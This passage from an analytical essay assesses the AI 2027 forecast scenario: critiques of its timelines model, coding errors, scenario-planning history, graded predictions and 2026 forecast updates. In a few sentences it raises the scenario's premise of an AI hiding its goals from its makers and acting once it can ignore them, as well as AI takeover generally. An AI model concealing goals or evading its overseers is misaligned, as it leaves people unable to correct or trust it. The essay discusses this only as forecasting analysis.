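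Lifland and his colleagues replied that an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time, so nobody should change one without the other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the test exposed a flaw, but thought the flaw made little difference to a forecast that starts at about 15 minutes. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it leaves the 10 percent figure without much support. That figure greatly affects the result, since the curve would become infinite after 90 months at 5 percent and after 22.5 months at 20 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary".

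titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, provided one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. They reach Jurkovic's threshold at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, except for one that levels off and never reaches it. The authors liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data allow many futures. They defended acceleration mainly by argument. On AXRP, Filan's podcast, Lifland said that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. He also thought that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five.

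Those are decent reasons to expect a bend eventually, but they don't establish when it will come. After the critique, Lifland worked out his intuition that substantial acceleration begins with tasks lasting weeks or months. By that standard, he found the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons. He still became more confident that growth would accelerate, and by 2026 he gave it a 90 percent chance. He told Filan that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

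Running the model backwards implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. A programming error caused this. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model made algorithmic progress about three times as fast, when Lifland had intended it to be less than twice as fast. Correcting the error delayed the median by nine months.

titotal found a different problem in benchmarks-and-gaps. The supplement shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which reaches the level of the best human in 2026, but the simulation never uses it. Lifland and Jurkovic entered their own ranges instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first said that they had left this out of the write-up, then withdrew the claim when they showed him the table. They agreed that the text had been unclear and that the RE-Bench step did not add much.

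The prominent graph of rising time horizons on the scenario's website showed a simplified curve, with its own coding error, rather than output from the model. Lifland had run out of time to replace it. The authors apologised, and pointed out that the model's typical path was lower than the curve in 2025, so new results would have compared more favourably with the model's actual output. Even so, readers could reasonably have taken the graph for the product of a simulation, which is what Marcus meant by fiction crafted to look like science.

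The team paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, whose comments had already prompted a revision in May. After all the corrections and improvements, Lifland's median under time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30. The 27-month delay is large for a median that was originally 28 months away. A 30 percent chance would still be alarming if the estimate is reliable.

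titotal doubted that any such number was good enough to base life decisions on, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that everyone has to guess anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school makes an assumption about when AI will transform legal work, even if they never put a date on it. In their view, modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone. One commenter disagreed, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, which he thought were worse than having no model.

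Other sources of dates are hardly more reliable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a replacement for both models, cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The authors are right that a published model has an advantage over a private hunch, since titotal found the programming error only because they had released the code. But a simulation built largely from its authors' guesses cannot be much more reliable than those guesses.

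### How much of the story came from the research

Habryka, who had defended the scenario's review process, thought that critics of the timelines model were criticizing the wrong thing. He described the model as a "sanity-check" on beliefs the authors already held, like a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post. Another commenter replied that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. Kokotajlo said that this went too far. After comparing memories with Lifland, he found Habryka's account somewhat accurate but thought it undersold the research, and he went through the supplements one at a time.

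The compute forecast most clearly shaped the story, because its numbers went straight into the text. It explains how OpenBrain can run so many AI workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that 5 percent of a stock equivalent to ten million Nvidia H100 chips would run about 200,000 automated researchers. A reader can dispute the inputs, but these numbers were not chosen to suit the plot. The security forecast had less influence. It confirmed that the model was likely to be stolen, and it guided some details of the cyberattacks.

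Early work on AI goals led the team to have the AIs in the story pursue, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. That work supports the team's choice only as one possibility among several.

For takeoff, the team used a simplified version of Davidson's model in a practice scenario it later scrapped. The team's own later work supplied the milestones and research speeds, though neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland could remember whether that work had changed the pace of events. The supplement gives a coherent account of how a superhuman coder could lead to superintelligence within a year, but much weaker grounds for expecting this to happen, because so much depends on a few small surveys and a disputed estimate of diminishing returns.

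The dates are the part of the story that depends least on the published model. Kokotajlo's original median of 2027 came from arguments about training AI agents and a "very crude" early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling helped move his median to 2028, but the team did not change the story's dates. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. This was a real test, but a lenient one, because the people who ran the model also chose most of its inputs.

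Lifland estimated that the timelines model took about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. The team sent the model's write-up to the people who reviewed later drafts of the scenario, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. Nobody raised titotal's criticisms before publication. The intense review that Habryka praised therefore gives readers little reason to trust the model. The model supports roughly what Marcus conceded, that a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027.

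In December 2025 the authors added a notice to both supplements saying that the forecasts rely "substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had earlier hesitated to add such a notice to the timelines forecast because he feared readers outside his circle would conclude the model was useless. He admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

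## What scenarios are good for, and how this one has fared

A scenario whose dates are partly guesswork can still be useful, depending on its purpose. Writing one can test whether a person's beliefs are consistent, or raise questions nobody had thought to ask. A scenario can also help people prepare for decisions, give critics specific claims to answer, reach readers who would never read a technical report, and predict events. AI 2027 serves some of these purposes much better than others.

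"Our goal is predictive accuracy", Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the front page, adding that the scenario was not a recommendation. Yet they called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. They still thought it worth attempting, just as they thought it worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan.

Lifland gave Filan a broader set of reasons. He said people talked about AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and a concrete scenario would give others something to build on or reject. It would also help those who agreed with it decide what to work on. And he wanted the subject to feel urgent to a wide audience, an aim that sometimes competes with accuracy.

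The Taiwan comparison fits Lifland's reasons better than it fits the front page. For a Taiwan war game published in January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, played the invasion 24 times under varying assumptions. The useful results showed which assumptions changed the outcome, such as whether American forces could fight from bases in Japan. AI 2027 is a single run with one fork near the end. The team's tabletop exercises, which have ended in many different ways, are much closer to what military planners do.

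### What planners want from a scenario

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, helped make scenarios a research tool. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener wrote that the purpose of scenarios was "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points". AI 2027 does this well. Its committee vote is a decision point that few people had pictured before. The team also learned about its own beliefs when it could not write a believable version of a longer pause.

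Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell in the early 1970s, judged a scenario by whether it changed how managers saw their business. In two 1985 articles for the Harvard Business Review, he recalled that Shell's first scenarios merely combined obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. His team then separated what was bound to happen from what was open, and its later scenarios alerted managers to a coming oil shock before the 1973 crisis. AI 2027 has changed how many readers see AI, but it does not separate the predictable from the open in Wack's way, and it describes both the growth in computing power and the outcome of the vote in the same confident present tense.

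Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that scenarios can reduce people's overconfidence in the future they already expect, because vivid detail makes other futures seem likelier than they are. This takes several scenarios, since people may just become overconfident in a single one. Lifland told Filan that the team added a second ending partly so that readers would not think it was too sure of the first. But the two endings share the same dates up to late 2027, so they don't offer a second view of when superhuman AI might arrive.

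J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to connect stories to probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article in Foreign Affairs. Scenario planners imagine a wide range of futures but seldom say how likely each is, while forecasters give good probabilities only for narrow questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario, whose answers would indicate which future is approaching, and having skilled forecasters estimate the probabilities of those answers.

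Something close to this now exists for AI 2027. The AI Digest, a website that Lifland co-founded, asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, says the survey helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'". Respondents expected AI to score 88 percent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 81 percent. Their forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. AI 2027 would have been easier to judge if it had included a list of such questions alongside the story, with a probability for each.

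### The likeliest story is not a typical one

Always choosing the most likely next event leaves out shocks, as the AI 2027 team illustrates with its example of a crash, a war and unrest. Lifland gave Filan a version with monthly probabilities. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent.

The most likely sequence of events can be atypical. If a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten flips is ten heads, but that happens only about once in 165 tries. A typical run includes about four tails. To write a typical future, an author would have to choose events at random according to their probabilities, then repeat the process for each new story. A dozen short scenarios made this way would have conveyed the team's uncertainty better than one polished scenario,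 but few people would have read them all.

Whether a particular event in the plot happens is therefore weak evidence for or against AI 2027, and the underlying trends are a fairer test.

### The record up to early 2026

Part of the case for trusting AI 2027 is a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that AIs would work through problems in written steps, and that companies would get better answers by using more computing power on each one. He also foresaw training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

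He was wrong about other things. He expected AI propaganda to be powerful by now, and has since acknowledged that it was less effective than he feared. He also underestimated how soon AI would reach expert-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He predicted 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

This is an impressive record for a blog post, but people remember the post because it did well and have forgotten many forecasts that did not. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to superhuman AI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. His scenario therefore left out the part that makes AI 2027 controversial. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team had "no illusions" about being as lucky a second time.

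Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, published the first systematic check of it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and found most of the descriptive predictions on track. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the figure to about 75 percent.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
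| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Growth in coding time horizon, against a central path of the April 2025 model | 1 | 1.04 |
| The same growth, against the graph on the website | 1 | 0.66 |

The two rows on time horizons use the same data. Progress was on schedule compared with the model, but a third too slow compared with the faulty graph that readers saw. The overall figure also depends on the method. It was 58 to 66 percent when averaged by category and 75 percent when averaged over individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo led with the lower result.

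The two forecasters do not seem to have been lenient in grading their own work, though people are right to be wary of self-grading. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a separate review on LessWrong, called the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82 percent by late September. That score came from letting the model try each problem several times and choosing the best attempt. The forecasters used the stricter score of 74.5 percent, a rise of only 2.5 points from the starting level of 72. They had predicted a rise of 13.

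AI 2027 did worst on the measure most important to its plot, how much AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasters concluded that they had overestimated the speedup for early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning.

### Marcus's predictions for the same year

At the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 dated predictions of his own, sorted by confidence, in *Review of past predictions*. He was highly confident that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year, that hallucinations would persist, that AI models would make little or no profit, and that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. These predictions held up well. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose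 a value from a drop-down menu.

Marcus did worse at predicting AI companies' valuations. He admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, then predicted with medium confidence that the big companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion by October.

Marcus's correct prediction about agents does not count against AI 2027, whose chapter on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents". AI 2027 differed from Marcus on coding. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by the following February. Marcus had allowed for an exception in narrow uses, but AI 2027's whole plot depends on one such use, coding.

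Marcus also made a prediction about the scenario in his May 2025 essay, giving only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advanced AI research by the end of that year. The AI 2027 team's lower estimate of the research speedup suggests he was right. He also wrote that AI 2027 almost certainly underestimated the time left to prepare for general intelligence "by years if not decades", but events in 2026 have made "decades" hard to defend.

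### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later after publication, then earlier again during 2026. Their updates used a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, citing faster growth in time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6.

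In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the real world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Because nobody could agree how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, they also changed their method to give weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that speedup at about two times. His median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030.

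Then METR, which had supplied the time-horizon data for the original forecast, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

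A year after Marcus announced that the scenario had "officially been postponed", Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The scenario had placed this speedup five months later. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

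The update does not vindicate the published research. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. If METR is right, the story's pace, which came largely from intuition, was a better guide than the model the team built to improve on it.

METR's estimate is shaky. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Marcus had expected AI to do well.

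Lifland and colleagues used several other methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. These methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they confirm one another less than they seem to.

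Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates moved in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent. The team's own record is a reason for similar caution, since Lifland's median for the automated coder moved by two years between winter and summer, before METR's report came out.

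None of this tests the second half of the story. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo said it was more speculative than his 2021 scenario because it forecasts about two years of ordinary progress and then an intelligence explosion. METR's finding is the first substantial evidence about whether that explosion is starting. But revenue, benchmark scores and research speed cannot show whether an AI will hide its goals from its makers, or what it would do once it had the power to ignore them. A forecast could therefore get all these numbers right through the end of 2026 and still be wrong about the takeover.

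### What the form costs

The title drew attention to the scenario, but Lifland told Filan that it also made people focus on dates more than the team had anticipated. He still thought that many readers had moved in the right direction by taking seriously the possibility that superhuman AI could come quickly. But the title made the scenario easy to criticise when the team's median forecasts moved later, and it will do so again if 2027 passes without the events the scenario describes.

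A single dramatic plot also draws attention away from less dramatic futures, as Roose had feared. Marcus complained that AI 2027 gave "no serious analysis of alternative scenarios at all". The timelines supplement does include long delays, but only as the tail of a probability curve, without a story to illustrate them. Readers finish with a clear picture of superintelligence in 2027 but none of a world where AI research stalls for ten years, or where AI mostly works and society adapts to it badly.

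The most serious harm, if Marcus is right, is that such stories speed up the race they warn against. He argued that they market AI companies, feed hawks' fears, and encourage short-sighted policies, such as planning around export controls when China will catch up anyway, instead of research into safer kinds of AI. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that any investor or official acted differently because of AI 2027. Investors already valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and AI companies' growing revenue more simply explains the investment that followed. The scenario may still have strengthened the belief that the race is unavoidable, since in both endings the US and Chinese governments make a deal only after superintelligence exists.

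### Rival scenarios

The best remedy for one vivid story may be other stories, and AI 2027 offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland told Filan that the results were disappointing given how much attention the project received. He said that some people submitted scenarios, but these were less exciting than the team had hoped, and he would have liked more work that built on the original.

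One of the most developed alternatives is *Slopworld*, by titotal, the physicist who criticized the timelines model in detail. In it, AI never becomes smarter than people. A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99 percent of its architects, and sells buildings designed by a chatbot with hidden human help. The buildings are mouldy and badly planned but cheap, so other industries copy the method. Experts disappear from air traffic control and the power grid, and an AI warning system mistakes a cluster of balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

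titotal labelled this story as probably not going to happen, and followed it with a sourced list of the present-day trends behind it and a discussion of how likely it was. That is a better way of presenting a scenario than calling it a "best guess". *Slopworld* also raises a question that AI 2027 hardly touches, namely what happens if institutions hand over control to AIs that are not good enough.

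Other critics wrote forecasts instead of stories. Taylor Gordon Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a list that is less entertaining than AI 2027 but will be easier to check. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most coders or AI researchers, and would not substantially speed up software projects. He also rejected AI 2027's prediction that by July 2027 people would be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month.

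The AI Futures Project's next scenario had a different purpose. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. This is close to what Marcus had found missing from AI 2027. He complained that working with China was "never even considered". Stating the purpose also makes the scenario easier to criticize fairly. One reader commented that the plan overlooks the possibility that the US government might simply take over the AI companies. That political objection does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

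The date still matters to the plan. It assumed that, without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, and four months later its authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz advised that any plan should work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and have a fallback if they take longer.
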